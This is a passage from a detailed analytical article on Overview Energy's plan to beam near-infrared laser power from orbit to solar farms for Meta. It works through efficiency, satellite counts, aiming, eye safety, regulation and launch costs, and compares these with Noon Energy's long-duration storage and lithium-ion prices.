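| Fibres and telescopes | 90% | Assumed | 126 |
| Clear air | 85% | Assumed | 107 |
| Light landing inside the farm | 80% | Assumed, for a large farm | 86 |
| Light hitting panels, not gaps | 50% | Assumed | 43 |
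| Farm's panels | 45% | Middle of Berte's range | 19.3 |
| Inverters and transformers | 96% | Assumed | 18.5 |

Less than 2% of the sunlight reaches the grid. With lasers that are 38% efficient, the share would be 1%. Sunlight in orbit is free, so the loss matters mainly because it requires bigger satellites and more of them.

Berte claimed a "DC-to-DC efficiency" of better than 20–25%, according to The Space Show. This is the electricity from the farm's panels as a share of the electricity the satellite feeds to its lasers. The figures in the table give 24% if all the light hits a panel, so the claim is plausible on that basis, but they give just under 10% when the light that misses is included. Lin and colleagues warn against comparing efficiencies measured between different points in a system.

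Much of the beam could fall in the gaps between rows of panels. Developers space the rows so that they don't shade each other, and panels often cover only about half of the ground. Panels that tilt towards the satellite would catch more of the beam, but some of it would still land on soil.

Under Overview's contracts, the customer bears that loss. Berte told MCJ that customers pay for the light in the beam as soon as it hits anything, "whether it's solar panel or dirt". He also said that Meta has reserved 2 GW of light, which the companies announced as 1 GW of electricity because they assume about 50% conversion. That 50% doesn't account for light that falls between the panels. At a farm with panels on half the ground, 2 GW of light would yield about 430 MW. Berte said the terms also include deposits, but not how large they are or whether Meta has paid any.

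### How bright the beam would be

Berte told MCJ that the beam would be at least 1–2 km across. Arena Magazine's *Making Space Lasers Boring* gives 2–5 km, about a megawatt per beam and a peak irradiance of 350 watts per square metre, roughly a third of midday sunlight. (The article's author is a friend of Berte's and has a small financial interest in Overview through his wife.) These figures are compatible only if many satellites point at the same farm. For a circle 2 km wide:

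- area: π × (1,000 m)² = 3.14 million square metres
- irradiance from one beam: 1 million watts ÷ 3.14 million square metres = 0.32 watts per square metre
- beams needed to reach the peak: 350 ÷ 0.32 = about 1,100

The width also determines how much light a farm can collect. The table assumes that each beam delivers 1 MW to the ground and lights its circle evenly.

| Beam width | Irradiance from one beam (W/m²) | Beams needed for 350 W/m² | Share caught by a round farm 1 km wide |
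|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.3 | 275 | 100% |
| 2 km | 0.32 | 1,100 | 25% |
| 5 km | 0.05 | 6,900 | 4% |

A real beam would be brighter in the middle, so a small farm would do somewhat better than this. But a 5 km beam makes sense only for the largest solar farms, such as those Berte says developers are building in the Middle East and Australia.

Overview has a reason to prefer wide beams anyway, since they need smaller optics. A perfect laser beam spreads to a width of 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ lens diameter, a formula Landis uses. At 976 nm, a 1 m lens in geosynchronous orbit would make a spot only 86 m wide. Overview's application allows for beams that spread at least 30 times as much as a perfect one. With the least spread-out of these, each optical fibre would need a telescope about 70 cm wide to make a 2 km spot, but only 30 cm wide for a 5 km spot.

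The first satellite could therefore be in orbit years before Overview can provide a useful service. The Space Show reports that Overview aims to deliver its first megawatt in 2030 and a gigawatt by the mid-2030s. One satellite's beam, spread over a 2 km farm, would be about 1/3,000 as strong as midday sunlight. That is probably too weak to start ordinary inverters, which turn a farm's output into grid electricity. Overview could use a narrower beam or a special receiver for a demonstration, but a normal farm would probably need dozens of satellites or more at once.

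At full strength, the beam would deliver 350 watts of near-infrared light per square metre. The farm would generate nearly 80% as much power from it as it does at noon, because its panels would convert the light more than twice as efficiently as sunlight.

### How many satellites make a gigawatt

Berte's "megawatt" per satellite probably means light, not electricity. Two football fields of panels would intercept about 14.6 MW of sunlight. At the efficiencies assumed above, this would put about 1.6 MW of light on the ground, but no more than 0.7 MW of electricity into the grid. If each satellite delivers 1 MW of light, the number needed for 1 GW of electricity is:

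- about 2,000 if all the light hits panels and half of it becomes electricity, as in Berte's description of the Meta deal
- about 4,600 if panels cover half the ground, convert 45% of the light and lose 4% in the inverters
- about 5,800 if a fifth of the light also misses the farm
- about 18,500 if 2 km beams shine on farms only 1 km wide

The estimate of 5,800 is reasonable for large farms. At the planned peak, a 2 km beam carries 1.1 GW of light, so Overview would have to spread the output of those satellites over five or six farms. All the satellites would have to be working and pointing at clear sites at the same time.

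Berte told MCJ that such numbers are now realistic, citing the more than 10,000 satellites in Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Starlink is good evidence that a company can mass-produce satellites. But its satellites are much smaller than Overview's would be and fly about 65 times closer to the Earth.

### Aiming from 36,000 km

A near-infrared laser in the middle of the solar farm would shine upwards as a beacon, and the satellite would lock onto it and send its beam back down. Arena Magazine reports that the beam must stay within a few hundred metres of its target. From geosynchronous orbit, 300 m is an angle of about 8 microradians, the width of a small coin seen from a couple of kilometres away.

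Other designs require much finer aim. Japan's space agency wants laser power from space to be accurate to 0.1 microradians, according to All About Circuits. From Overview's orbit, that would be less than 4 m on the ground. The beam in Landis's lunar design is about 1.9 microradians wide, while Overview's 2 km beam would be 56 microradians wide. Overview's difficulty comes more from having thousands of satellites, each of which must hold its aim while its large, lightweight arrays flex and its motors vibrate. A beacon helps because it lets a spacecraft correct for its own vibration in real time, as Landis explains.

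The satellite has to aim about 18 microradians (650 m on the ground) to one side of where it sees the beacon, because the satellite and the ground move while light travels between them. This offset is predictable, so software can allow for it. Overview tried the beacon method in its 2025 aircraft test, at a much shorter range.

### Clouds, distant farms and eclipses

Thick cloud would block the beam and hide the beacon, so Berte's solution is to send the light somewhere else. He told MCJ that a typical solar farm loses only 20–30% of its potential to cloud, and that bands of cloud 100–200 km wide usually have clearer gaps of 1,000 km or more between them. By this reasoning, the satellites, which are the expensive part, could keep sending power when one farm is clouded over. Meta has ties to dozens of solar farms and would tell Overview where to send Meta's share.

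Suppose Meta needs five clear farms at once to get a gigawatt, and each farm is cloudy a quarter of the time. If Meta had ten farms with unrelated weather, at least five would be clear about 98% of the time. With seven farms, that would fall to 76%. Farms in one region often cloud over together, so Meta would have to spread them across a large part of the country and rely on the grid to link them to its data centres.

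Overview also hopes to share satellites between continents. Berte told MCJ that one cluster of satellites could supply California before dawn, switch to western Europe for its evening peak and then return to California, selling power for 16–20 hours a day. He wants three clusters, one over the eastern Americas, one over Africa and one south of Myanmar.

A drawback of the California–Europe plan is that a satellite midway between Los Angeles and Madrid would appear only about 17° above the horizon from either city. At that angle, a 2 km beam would stretch into an ellipse nearly 7 km long. It would also pass through almost three times as much air as a beam from a satellite due south of a Texas farm, which would cut the 85% transmission assumed earlier to about 64%. A satellite closer to California's longitude would serve California better but might not reach much of Europe. Switching between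 farms within North America is more practical, but night falls at roughly the same time on farms there.

Eclipses are a smaller problem. Berte estimates that the satellites would be in sunlight 99.2% of the time, which leaves about 70 hours of darkness a year. Most of it comes in the weeks around the equinoxes, when satellites in geosynchronous orbit pass through the Earth's shadow for up to about 70 minutes a night. This happens around midnight at the longitude below the satellite, when solar farms there would be relying on the beam. Satellites in a cluster would lose sunlight at almost the same time. A 1 GW data centre would need about 1.2 GWh of storage to run through the longest eclipse, an amount that lithium-ion batteries routinely provide.

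### Microwaves and mirrors

Most earlier designs used microwaves because they pass through cloud. The main obstacle is their long wavelength. By the same spot-size formula, a transmitter 1 km wide sending microwaves with a 5.2 cm wavelength would make a spot about 4.5 km across. A transmitter that large has to be assembled in orbit, whereas Overview wants satellites that unfold by themselves.

Berte also objects to the microwave receiver. Arena Magazine reports that US rules limit public exposure to about 10 watts of microwaves per square metre, so a beam within the limit would need 100 square kilometres of receiving antennas to collect 1 GW. Unlike solar panels, these antennas would produce nothing without the beam. Overview's solar farms would need about 17 square kilometres to produce 1 GW of electricity at peak irradiance, and many of them already exist. If a microwave operator could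 fence off the receiver and use 100 watts per square metre, it would need only 10 square kilometres. But it would also need a reliable way to keep people and aircraft out of the beam or to shut it off, a requirement Overview wants to avoid.

Microwave systems could supply one place steadily in almost any weather, which Overview's system cannot. *Assess Space-Based Solar Power in European-Scale Power System Decarbonization*, a 2025 study of microwave designs, emphasises their stable, near-continuous output. NASA's *Space-Based Solar Power* (2024) examined two designs, each of which would deliver about 2 GW from geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. One would generate power 99% of the year by using movable reflectors to keep sunlight on its panels. The other, a simpler flat design, would generate power about 60% of the year, according to EEPower, but is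 easier to build because engineers have already demonstrated the hardware.

Reflect Orbital, an American start-up, wants to use orbiting mirrors instead of lasers to send sunlight to solar farms after dark, and its founder imagines customers ordering light through an app, according to The Washington Times (2025). This approach is simpler and would deliver more power. Each square metre of a mirror that reflects 90% of the light at a 45° angle would send about 740 watts to the ground, compared with 146 for Overview's panels. Solar farms convert sunlight less efficiently than they would convert Overview's beam, but each square metre of mirror would still yield more than twice as much electricity if all the light landed on panels.

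Much of the sunlight reflected from a flat mirror in orbit would miss the farm, because the Sun is a disc, not a point, and its reflected light spreads out as it travels. A study for the European Space Agency notes that the spot grows in proportion to the mirror's distance. From about 500 km up, it is roughly 5 km wide, and from Overview's orbit it would be more than 300 km. Mirrors therefore have to fly low, where each one passes over a farm in minutes. They also enter the Earth's shadow in the middle of the night, so Berte argues that they can help only for a few hours around dawn and dusk. Astronomers and conservationists also worry about the visible light, although Dezeen reports that the US communications regulator has licensed Reflect Orbital's satellite.

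| | Overview's infrared beam | Microwaves | Low-orbit mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Existing large solar farms | New antennas over 10–100 km² per GW | Existing large solar farms |
| Spot width | 1–5 km | Several km | About 5 km or more |
| Thick cloud | Blocks the beam | Little effect | Blocks most of the light |
| Hours of service | Any clear hour, except short eclipses | 60–99% of the year, depending on design | A few hours around dawn and dusk |

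Microwaves would be the best match for a data centre that needs firm power, if somebody could build the system. Overview's design suits Meta's timetable better because Overview can start with existing receivers and add satellites one at a time, but Meta would have to accept a supply that varies with the weather.

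## What Overview has tested, and the safety and licensing questions that remain

Overview has tested its system outside the laboratory once, from an aircraft in November 2025. The flight showed that the company can aim a laser at solar panels from a moving aircraft and generate electricity. Nobody has yet sent useful power from orbit to the ground by any method. Overview wants to be selling power from orbit by 2030.

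### The 2025 flight

Overview mounted its lasers and optics in a Cessna Caravan, a small turboprop plane, and flew it at night in crosswinds about 5 km up. According to Enlit World, the system locked onto an infrared beacon on the ground and sent a near-infrared beam down to a receiver made of standard solar panels.

Berte said the plane transmitted "multiple thousands of watts", according to SpaceNews' *Overview Energy demonstrates technologies for space solar power*. Overview does not seem to have published how much electricity the panels produced, how long the beam lasted or what share of the light hit the receiver. Without those figures, the flight provides evidence about aiming but little evidence about efficiency.

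The received power may have been small. Enlit World calls the beam eye-safe, and international limits allow a person to stare at a single 976 nm laser (one of the wavelengths in Overview's patent application) with an intensity of up to about 36 watts per square metre. To stay below that, a 3 kW beam would have to be at least 10 m wide at the ground. Panels that converted 45% of the light would then produce no more than 16 watts per square metre, or 160 watts from a 10 square metre receiver.

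A battery took the place of the satellite's solar panels, according to TechSpot. The flight therefore did not test the patented direct wiring between solar cells and laser diodes.

Overview also has to aim its beam much more precisely. Berte told Arena Magazine that the optics on the next test satellite will be 5–10 times bigger than those on the plane, which should make the beam 5–10 times steadier. He said this gets Overview about halfway to the control it needs from geosynchronous orbit. Depending on what he meant by halfway, the plane's aim was between 10 and 100 times too loose for geosynchronous orbit. That would be an error of roughly 0.4–4 m at 5 km, which is small enough to hit a receiver with a beam 10 m wide.

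The flight was a fairly good test of how the atmosphere affects the beam. The beam passed through the lowest 5 km, which holds nearly half of the air and most of the water vapour. A beam from orbit would also cross the rest, but that air is thin and dry.

### How the flight compares with other tests

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, holds the clearest record for sending power a long way by laser. In a 2025 ground test in New Mexico, its receiver produced more than 800 watts for 30 seconds from a laser 8.6 km away. This figure isn't directly comparable with Overview's because it measures electricity received, while Overview's measures power sent. DARPA also used a purpose-built receiver and kept both the laser and receiver still.

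PowerLight Technologies, an American company, has beamed power from the ground up to a flying drone. In tests in 2026, its laser tracked the drone at altitudes up to 5,000 feet (1.5 km), according to GeekWire. The company reports that the laser delivered "kilowatt-class" power and kept the drone in the air for hours. These tests are better evidence of sustained tracking of a moving target than anything Overview has published.

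In the best recent microwave test on the ground, the Naval Research Laboratory sent 1.6 kW over 1 km, according to the U.S. Navy. Tests in orbit have covered only tiny distances. In 2023, Caltech sent microwaves to two receivers about a foot (30 cm) from the transmitter and lit a pair of LEDs.

| Test | Method | Distance | Power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview, 2025 | Laser, plane to ground | 5 km | Several kW sent; received power unpublished | Unpublished |
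| DARPA, 2025 | Laser, ground to ground | 8.6 km | Over 800 W received | 30 seconds |
| PowerLight, 2026 | Laser, ground to drone | Up to 1.5 km | About a kilowatt | Flights of several hours |
| Naval Research Laboratory | Microwaves, ground to ground | 1 km | 1.6 kW | Not given |
| Caltech, 2023 | Microwaves, within one spacecraft | 30 cm | Enough for two LEDs | Brief |

The US military had planned a larger orbital test. Northrop Grumman received a $100 million contract for Arachne, a satellite that would have turned sunlight into microwaves and beamed them to the ground. The launch slipped from 2025 to late 2027, and the Air Force Research Laboratory then scrapped the mission, according to Breaking Defense's *Why DoD, Silicon Valley now are betting on solar power beaming sats*. Its programme manager said ground tests had already taught the laboratory more than 99% of what it wanted to know.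 Even if that is true, the cancellation leaves Overview without a government test in orbit to learn from.

### The steps from 2028 to a gigawatt

Overview has booked a place on Bandwagon-7, a shared SpaceX launch planned for early 2028. SpaceNews reports that Overview's satellite will use the same types of lasers and optics as the plane and send "many kilowatts". If Overview misses the flight, it will have to wait for another, because shared launches are seldom delayed for one customer.

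Meta is helping to pay for this test, according to Space Frontier Foundation's *Space Solar Power Draws New Energy, Defense, and Data Center Demand*, which cites an interview with Meta's head of net zero and sustainability. The amount is not public. The funding makes Meta's commitment to Overview more than a free option, and makes it more likely that Overview has already received something from the deal. Overview still needs more money. Berte said in December 2025 that the company was working on another funding round for its satellites and factories, but a year later it has not announced one.

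The first satellite in geosynchronous orbit could follow as soon as 2030 and would deliver about a megawatt. Berte expects it to weigh about twice as much as today's large communications satellites, with an array that unfolds in orbit making up at least 90% of it.

Meta gives the delivery date as "as early as 2030", while Overview's website says the "early 2030s". Both can be right, because one satellite would provide at most a thousandth of Meta's gigawatt. In CleanTechnica's *US Air Force Sets Its Sights On Space Solar Power* (2026), Overview says it will be capable of more than a gigawatt in the early 2030s, somewhat sooner than the mid-2030s date Berte gave in February. To go from one satellite at the end of 2030 to a gigawatt at the end of 2034, Overview would have to launch between one and four satellites a day, depending on whether the gigawatt takes 2,000 satellites or 5,800. The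 early 2030s therefore seem too early for the full amount, even if every test succeeds.

### What the 2028 test can prove

*Overview Energy debuts airborne power beaming milestone for space based solar power* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the demonstration is meant to prove that the whole chain works from space. It would be the first test of Overview's lasers in vacuum, with radiators cooling them and, presumably, solar cells powering them. A good result would settle several uncertainties about whether the system works in these conditions.

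It could also go a long way toward showing whether Overview can aim its beam accurately enough. From geosynchronous orbit, the beam has to stay within about 300 m of its target. From 500 km up, the same angle is about 4 m on the ground. Published measurements showing that the beam stayed within 4 m would mean that Overview's tracking is good enough for the higher orbit, at least on a small satellite. The low orbit is harder in one respect, because the satellite has to swing its beam by almost a degree per second as it passes overhead, while a geosynchronous satellite barely has to turn.

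The passes will be short, because a satellite 500 km up stays more than 30° above the horizon for only about three and a half minutes, even when it goes directly overhead. In the middle of the night it will usually be in the Earth's shadow, so a test then would have to run on a battery. Overview can use this satellite to show that solar panels respond to the beam after dark, but not to show that it can supply power steadily through the night.

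The demonstration will also show little about how well a satellite can hold its aim while a 200 m array flexes. One satellite won't show how thousands would share a target, how long the lasers would last in geosynchronous orbit, or whether an ordinary solar farm's inverters would work with the beam. Overview plans to learn most of this from satellites whose power it has already begun selling.

### Is the beam safe to look at?

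Berte told Arena Magazine that people could stand in the beam and stare at it for eight hours a day for the rest of their lives. He calls the system passively safe, meaning that nobody has to do anything to keep it safe. Overview Energy says on its website that this is because the beam is wide and the light comes from satellites that are far apart.

Both reasons matter because the eye, like a magnifying glass, focuses light from a distant point onto a tiny spot on the retina, which can overheat even when the light feels harmless on the skin. Near-infrared light reaches the retina too, but people can't see it, so they don't blink or look away.

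The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body, publishes exposure limits that account for this. The international standard for laser products, IEC 60825-1, uses essentially the same limits for the retina and skin. For wavelengths between 700 and 1,050 nm, the limit for staring at one point of laser light for more than ten seconds is:

10 × 10^(0.002 × (wavelength in nm − 700)) watts per square metre

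The table gives the results for the shortest and longest wavelengths in Overview's patent application.

| Limit for long exposure (W/m²) | 808 nm | 976 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, one point of light | 16 | 36 |
| Retina, light spread evenly over a patch of sky 5.7° wide | 620 | 1,350 |
| Skin | 3,300 | 7,100 |
| Cornea and lens, from ICNIRP's limits for lamps and other non-laser sources | 100 | 100 |

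One satellite with a 2 km beam would provide 0.32 watts per square metre, about a hundredth of the single-point limit at 976 nm and a fiftieth of the limit at 808 nm. But at the planned peak of 350 watts per square metre, the combined light would be about 10 times the limit at 976 nm and 21 times the limit at 808 nm if it all came from one place in the sky.

Separate satellites form separate images on the retina, and the heat from each can flow into the cooler tissue around it. Safety assessors therefore check each source alone, then every group of neighbouring sources, with a higher limit for groups that cover more of the sky. By these rules, 350 watts per square metre would be safe for the retina if the satellites were spread evenly over a patch of sky at least 0.9° wide at 976 nm, or 2.3° at 808 nm. (The Sun is about 0.5° wide.) In geosynchronous orbit, those patches are roughly 600 and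 1,500 km across. That spacing seems achievable, but Overview has not said how far apart its satellites will be.

The limit for the cornea and lens is harder to meet. ICNIRP recommends no more than 100 watts per square metre of infrared for exposures longer than about 17 minutes, to prevent injury to the cornea and possible cataracts. It wrote this limit for sources such as lamps and furnaces, but infrared from a laser heats the lens in much the same way. Someone who lay on the ground and looked straight at the satellites would receive three and a half times the limit. Direct sunlight contains more than 400 watts per square metre of infrared, so it would also exceed the limit for anyone who faced it that long. People don't look at the sun for that long, and their brows shade their eyes when they look ahead. For people going about their work, the beam is probably no worse for the lens than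 a sunny day, but Berte's claim about staring at it for eight hours a day is inconsistent with the limit.

Skin is less of a concern, since the peak is at most about a tenth of the limit. Berte told SpaceNews that standing in the beam during the day would feel like being on a white sand beach or in snow on a sunny day.

Overview's website also describes the beam as safer than a supermarket barcode scanner, which typically emits less than a milliwatt. The comparison is fair for one satellite, whose beam would deliver about 0.01 milliwatts into a wide-open pupil. At full strength, the combined beams would deliver about 13 milliwatts, and whether the comparison was still fair would depend entirely on how widely the satellites were spread.

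### Binoculars and too many beams

Binoculars with 50 mm lenses, a common size, would increase the light from one satellite about 50-fold, to 16 watts per square metre. That is below the limit at 976 nm and right at the limit at 808 nm. For the whole group to stay within the limit at 976 nm when viewed through these binoculars, the satellites would have to be spread across about 3° of sky instead of 0.9°.

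An amateur telescope is more dangerous. One with a 20 cm mirror could increase the light 800-fold, to 260 watts per square metre from a single satellite, seven times the limit at 976 nm. Three-quarters of a 2 km beam would land outside a farm 1 km wide, where neighbours might use a telescope at night without knowing the beam is there. Overview could reduce this risk by widening the beam or by serving only farms large enough to contain it. Warning signs would also help, but a system that needs them would not be passively safe in Berte's sense.

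The claim's other weakness is that the figure of 350 watts per square metre depends on how many satellites the operator points at one farm. Meta's gigawatt might take 5,800 satellites. If all of them pointed at the same 2 km circle, they would deliver about 1,850 watts per square metre, nearly twice the strength of midday sunlight and above the retinal limit for a patch of sky 5.7° wide. Spreading the satellites more widely across the sky would protect the retina but not prevent the heating. Although one satellite is passively safe for the naked eye, a large constellation is safe only if its operator prevents this concentration through software, a limit on each beacon or rules about which satellites can serve which farm.

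### Aircraft, other satellites and astronomy

An airliner would cross a 2 km beam in about eight seconds, too briefly to harm anyone on board at the planned strength. The beam is a greater concern for pilots wearing night-vision goggles, which amplify near-infrared light, especially at the shorter wavelengths. Camera chips also detect near-infrared light, so the invisible beam could dazzle cameras on drones, security systems or cars driving past the farm.

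Satellites in low orbit would pass through the beam in a quarter of a second. Many of them find their orientation from the stars using small cameras called star trackers, which a sudden bright light could briefly blind. The light would be more concentrated in higher orbits, close to the transmitter. Overview's website says the beam is safe for aircraft and spacecraft, but the company has not published the analysis behind that claim.

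Astronomers are likely to object more to the satellites than to the beam. Telescope filters can block the beam's narrow range of wavelengths, and only observatories near a receiving farm would receive much scattered light. But the satellites would reflect sunlight. A typical communications satellite in geosynchronous orbit is far too faint to see without a telescope. One with a hundred times the area could be just visible to the naked eye in a dark sky, and there would be thousands of them. They would stay lit almost all night, unlike satellites in low orbit, which fade when they enter the Earth's shadow. Their actual brightness would depend on the angle and coating of the arrays, which Overview could adjust.

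Some effects on the ground also need study. According to Arena Magazine, Overview's own review of the biological research found only one animal that may see the beam, a fish called the Nile tilapia. Heat would affect more species, because land that received a third of midday sunlight through the night would stay warmer than its surroundings. The soil between the panels would absorb much of that energy.

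### Weapons and interference

Henry Hertzfeld, who researches space policy at George Washington University, doubts that all the safety questions have answers. He told the Washington Post in *This far-out idea could enable solar panels to work at night* that the system could interfere with communications or flight navigation, even if nobody intends it as a weapon. He also questioned whether enough rockets would be available to launch so many satellites.

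Al-Shakarchi said there is "no chance" of the beam being used as a weapon, because anyone who can stand in the sun can stand under it. The physics mostly supports him. Berte estimated for Arena Magazine that melting steel takes about 450,000 watts per square metre. Even 5,800 satellites aimed at one spot would deliver less than 0.5% of that. Overview also couldn't simply narrow the beam after building a satellite, because the fibres and telescopes would set a minimum width. An independent engineer could confirm this from the design, which would be more convincing than a promise about how the company will operate the satellite.

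But a weapon doesn't have to melt its target. Berte himself included blinding a sensor among the things a weapon might do, and a beam at the planned strength could blind some cameras. Whatever the beams can do, foreign governments may also be uneasy about a fleet of steerable lasers above them whose operator has a contract with the US Air Force.

Hertzfeld's concern about interference seems weaker for radio than for optical systems. GPS and aircraft radios use frequencies of up to a few gigahertz, while a 976 nm laser operates at about 307,000 GHz, so the beam itself should not disturb them. The satellites' power equipment could emit radio noise, which engineers routinely handle with shielding and testing. However, some self-driving cars measure distance with lasers at 905 nm, close to the 915 nm that Overview lists as an option, and a strong beam nearby could swamp their sensors. Choosing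 another wavelength would avoid most of that interference.

### Who has to approve it

No single regulator covers the whole system. Overview would have to deal with several, mostly in the United States at first:

- **The Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** licenses the radio links that control American satellites, and reviews plans for avoiding space debris.
- **The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)** licenses rocket launches and can review their payloads. It also assesses outdoor lasers that could affect aircraft. FAA's *Chapter 29. Outdoor Laser Operations* defines a laser as a source of "visible or invisible light", so an infrared beam is included.
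- **The Food and Drug Administration** sets safety standards for laser products.
- **The Laser Clearinghouse**, run by the US military, checks whether a laser might hit other satellites. Military laser operators have to use it, but private companies generally take part by choice.
- **The International Telecommunication Union (ITU)**, a United Nations agency, coordinates radio frequencies and the positions in geostationary orbit that go with them. Its radio rules stop at 3,000 GHz, so they cover the satellites' radios but not the beam.

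The FCC and the ITU can therefore approve the satellites without judging whether the beam is safe, and US laser rules mostly predate the idea of lighting several square kilometres from space. No US agency seems to have clear authority over the beam as a whole. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires the US government to authorise and supervise what American companies do in space, so one of its agencies will probably have to take the lead. Selling power in Europe would also require approval from European regulators.

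By early December 2026, Overview had not announced an application to any of these bodies. That is not alarming for a launch in early 2028, but the company should file for its radio licence during 2027. FCC applications are normally public, and Overview's would probably reveal the satellite's orbit and size, and perhaps how the company plans to keep its beam away from aircraft.

The FCC approved Reflect Orbital's mirror satellite despite objections to its visible light. That is somewhat encouraging for Overview, because its beam is invisible and a single test satellite would be a modest request. The approval is weaker precedent for thousands of satellites, with hundreds pointing at the same farm. The safety case for that depends on spacing and control, which the 2028 test will not cover.

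### The Air Force contract

The Air Force is paying less than $1 million for Overview's year-long study, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the work was "early in the process". The Air Force will decide on next steps after seeing the findings, which should arrive around May 2027. Berte said Overview was talking to defence officials about more funding.

The study covers bases in possible war zones, such as Guam, where an enemy could attack fuel deliveries; remote bases in places like Alaska or Greenland; and places that have lost their electricity and need it back quickly, for military or humanitarian reasons. Militaries pay far more for electricity in such places than data centres do, so the Air Force could become a customer before Overview's power is cheap enough for Meta.

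Alaska would be a difficult place to start. From Fairbanks, a satellite above the equator is never more than about 17° above the horizon, so the beam's footprint would stretch as much as in Berte's California–Europe plan. Guam is much closer to the equator, and the beam could come from almost overhead, but an island base would need a large solar farm to receive it, which an enemy could also attack.

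## What each system would have to cost

Noon and Overview both need a lot of money upfront, which they have to earn back from the electricity they deliver. A battery for multi-day lulls in wind and sun sits idle most of the year, so there are few chances to earn money from it. A satellite can work for most of the day, but its upfront cost includes the launch into orbit.

### The cost of a stored kilowatt-hour

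The cost of a kilowatt-hour (kWh) from a battery has two parts:

cost per delivered kWh = (annualised capital cost ÷ yearly output) + (price of charging electricity ÷ round-trip efficiency)

Annualised capital cost is the yearly payment that pays off the purchase price with interest. The calculations below set it at 10% of the price, which clears the debt in 20 years at just under 8% interest. They leave out maintenance and replacement cells, so they somewhat understate the cost of every option.

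The table assumes that electricity for charging costs 4 cents per kWh, close to the global benchmark of $39 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for a new solar farm. *Battery storage costs hit record lows*, in PCIM News, reports that benchmark from the research firm BloombergNEF. The table also assumes a round-trip efficiency of 50%, the minimum in Noon's California grant.

| Price per kWh of capacity | Full cycles a year | Capital cost per delivered kWh | Charging cost per delivered kWh | Total |
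|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10 | $0.20 | $0.08 | $0.28 |
| $20 | 50 | $0.04 | $0.08 | $0.12 |
| $100 | 10 | $1.00 | $0.08 | $1.08 |
| $100 | 50 | $0.20 | $0.08 | $0.28 |

A battery that costs five times as much has to run five times as often to deliver power at the same price. At ten cycles a year, cutting the price of capacity from $100 to $20 saves 80 cents per kWh, while raising efficiency from 50% to 80% saves only 3 cents. At 50 cycles a year with capacity at $20, charging makes up two-thirds of the cost, so efficiency matters much more.

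A 100-hour battery might not manage 50 full cycles a year, though. At 50% efficiency, it would have to charge at about 2.7 times its discharge power to do so. If it can charge only as fast as it discharges, it is limited to about 29 cycles a year, and the cost at $20 rises to 15 cents.

### Noon's claims

Noon Energy advertises a system cost below $20 per kWh and firm power for "only 6 cents/kWh", but has not published data to support either figure. In January 2026 Latitude Media described $20 as a target, the same as Form Energy's. That description is more believable, because Noon was still preparing to start manufacturing.

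At $20 per kWh, Noon's first project for Meta, which is 2.5 GWh, would cost $50 million, and the full 100 GWh would cost $2 billion. The first project will almost certainly cost more per kWh, because Noon will be building its first commercial modules. At $100 per kWh, that project would cost $250 million, more than five times what Noon said in April it had raised.

A price per kWh also means little without a duration, because longer storage spreads the cost of the power equipment over more hours. Suppose the power equipment costs $1,500 per kilowatt and the tanks cost $5 per kWh (both invented figures):

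- 10 hours: $1,500 ÷ 10 + $5 = $155 per kWh
- 100 hours: $1,500 ÷ 100 + $5 = $20 per kWh
- 200 hours: $1,500 ÷ 200 + $5 = $12.50 per kWh

The same hardware could therefore look expensive or very cheap. For 100 hours of storage, $20 per kWh comes to $2,000 per kW, which has to cover the cells, blowers, insulation, tanks and containers.

In the modelling by Sepulveda and colleagues, long-duration storage had to cost $20 per kWh or less to bring much benefit. That figure covers only the part that stores energy, not the power equipment, so a complete Noon system at $20 per kWh would be well below the threshold. At $100, Noon would probably be above it unless most of the cost was in the cells, which count as power equipment.

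The claim of 6 cents for firm power is harder to believe. At the target price, 100 hours of storage would add 2.3 cents to each kWh of round-the-clock supply, leaving 3.7 cents for generation. If 60% of the supply passed through the battery at 50% efficiency, each kWh delivered would require 1.6 kWh of generation. Solar power would have to cost at most 2.3 cents per kWh, well below the benchmark, even if none went to waste. At 80% efficiency, it could cost up to 3.2 cents.

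Noon's pilot implies a much higher cost. The plan for East Palo Alto calls for 20 kW of solar panels for each kilowatt of firm power. American solar farms cost about $1.07 per watt to build, according to Energy Department figures in Joule Post's *Utility-Scale Solar Farm Cost per MW* (2026). At that price, the panels alone would add 24 cents to each firm kWh before any income from surplus power. A large project in a sunny place, with some wind power and a buyer for its surplus, would have a much lower net cost. Noon should say which site and efficiency the 6-cent figure is based on.

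### What lithium-ion costs now

BloombergNEF's 2025 survey found a global average price of $117 per kWh for a complete lithium-ion system, down 31% in a year, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025). The average was $73 in China and $219 in the United States. For 2035, BloombergNEF forecasts $108 for American systems that use Chinese batteries, still more than five times Noon's target.

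The price of battery packs for stationary storage then rose 23% in 2026, to $89 per kWh after inflation, according to BloombergNEF's December survey, which 陆 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*. A pack is only part of a complete system. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the wider rise in battery prices to trade disruptions and soaring demand for storage. BloombergNEF expects average pack prices to fall again in 2027.

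The increase is about $17 per kWh of capacity, which adds half a cent to each kWh delivered if the battery is used every night and 17 cents if it is used ten times a year. At the 2025 American price, lithium-ion storage would deliver power for about 11 cents per kWh when used nightly, including the cost of charging at 85% efficiency, and for $2.24 per kWh when used ten times a year. Noon's system could cost five times its target and still provide multi-day storage for half that $2.24.

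If Noon did hit its target, its battery would cost almost as little as lithium-ion even for nightly use. Enough lithium-ion storage for a 14-hour night costs about $3,070 per kilowatt at the American price, compared with $2,000 for 100 hours of Noon's storage. But Noon's lower efficiency would bring its total cost to about 12 cents per kWh, compared with 11 for lithium-ion. Noon's battery would also have to recharge at nearly three times its discharge power to be full again by the next evening, and the extra use would wear out the cells sooner. Graves doesn't plan to compete for nightly use. He told Energy-Storage.news that lithium-ion is better at peak power and quick response, and that Noon could provide most of the energy capacity alongside it.

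### What it costs to launch a kilowatt

For Overview, launch is the easiest cost to estimate:

launch cost per delivered kilowatt = satellite mass per delivered kilowatt × launch price per kilogram

Published launch prices vary enormously, partly because they measure different things. In *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000 in the Space Shuttle*, Brown (2026) warns that figures for the Shuttle, Falcon and Starship are not directly comparable, and that forecasts below $100 per kilogram assume full reuse, frequent flights and full payloads.

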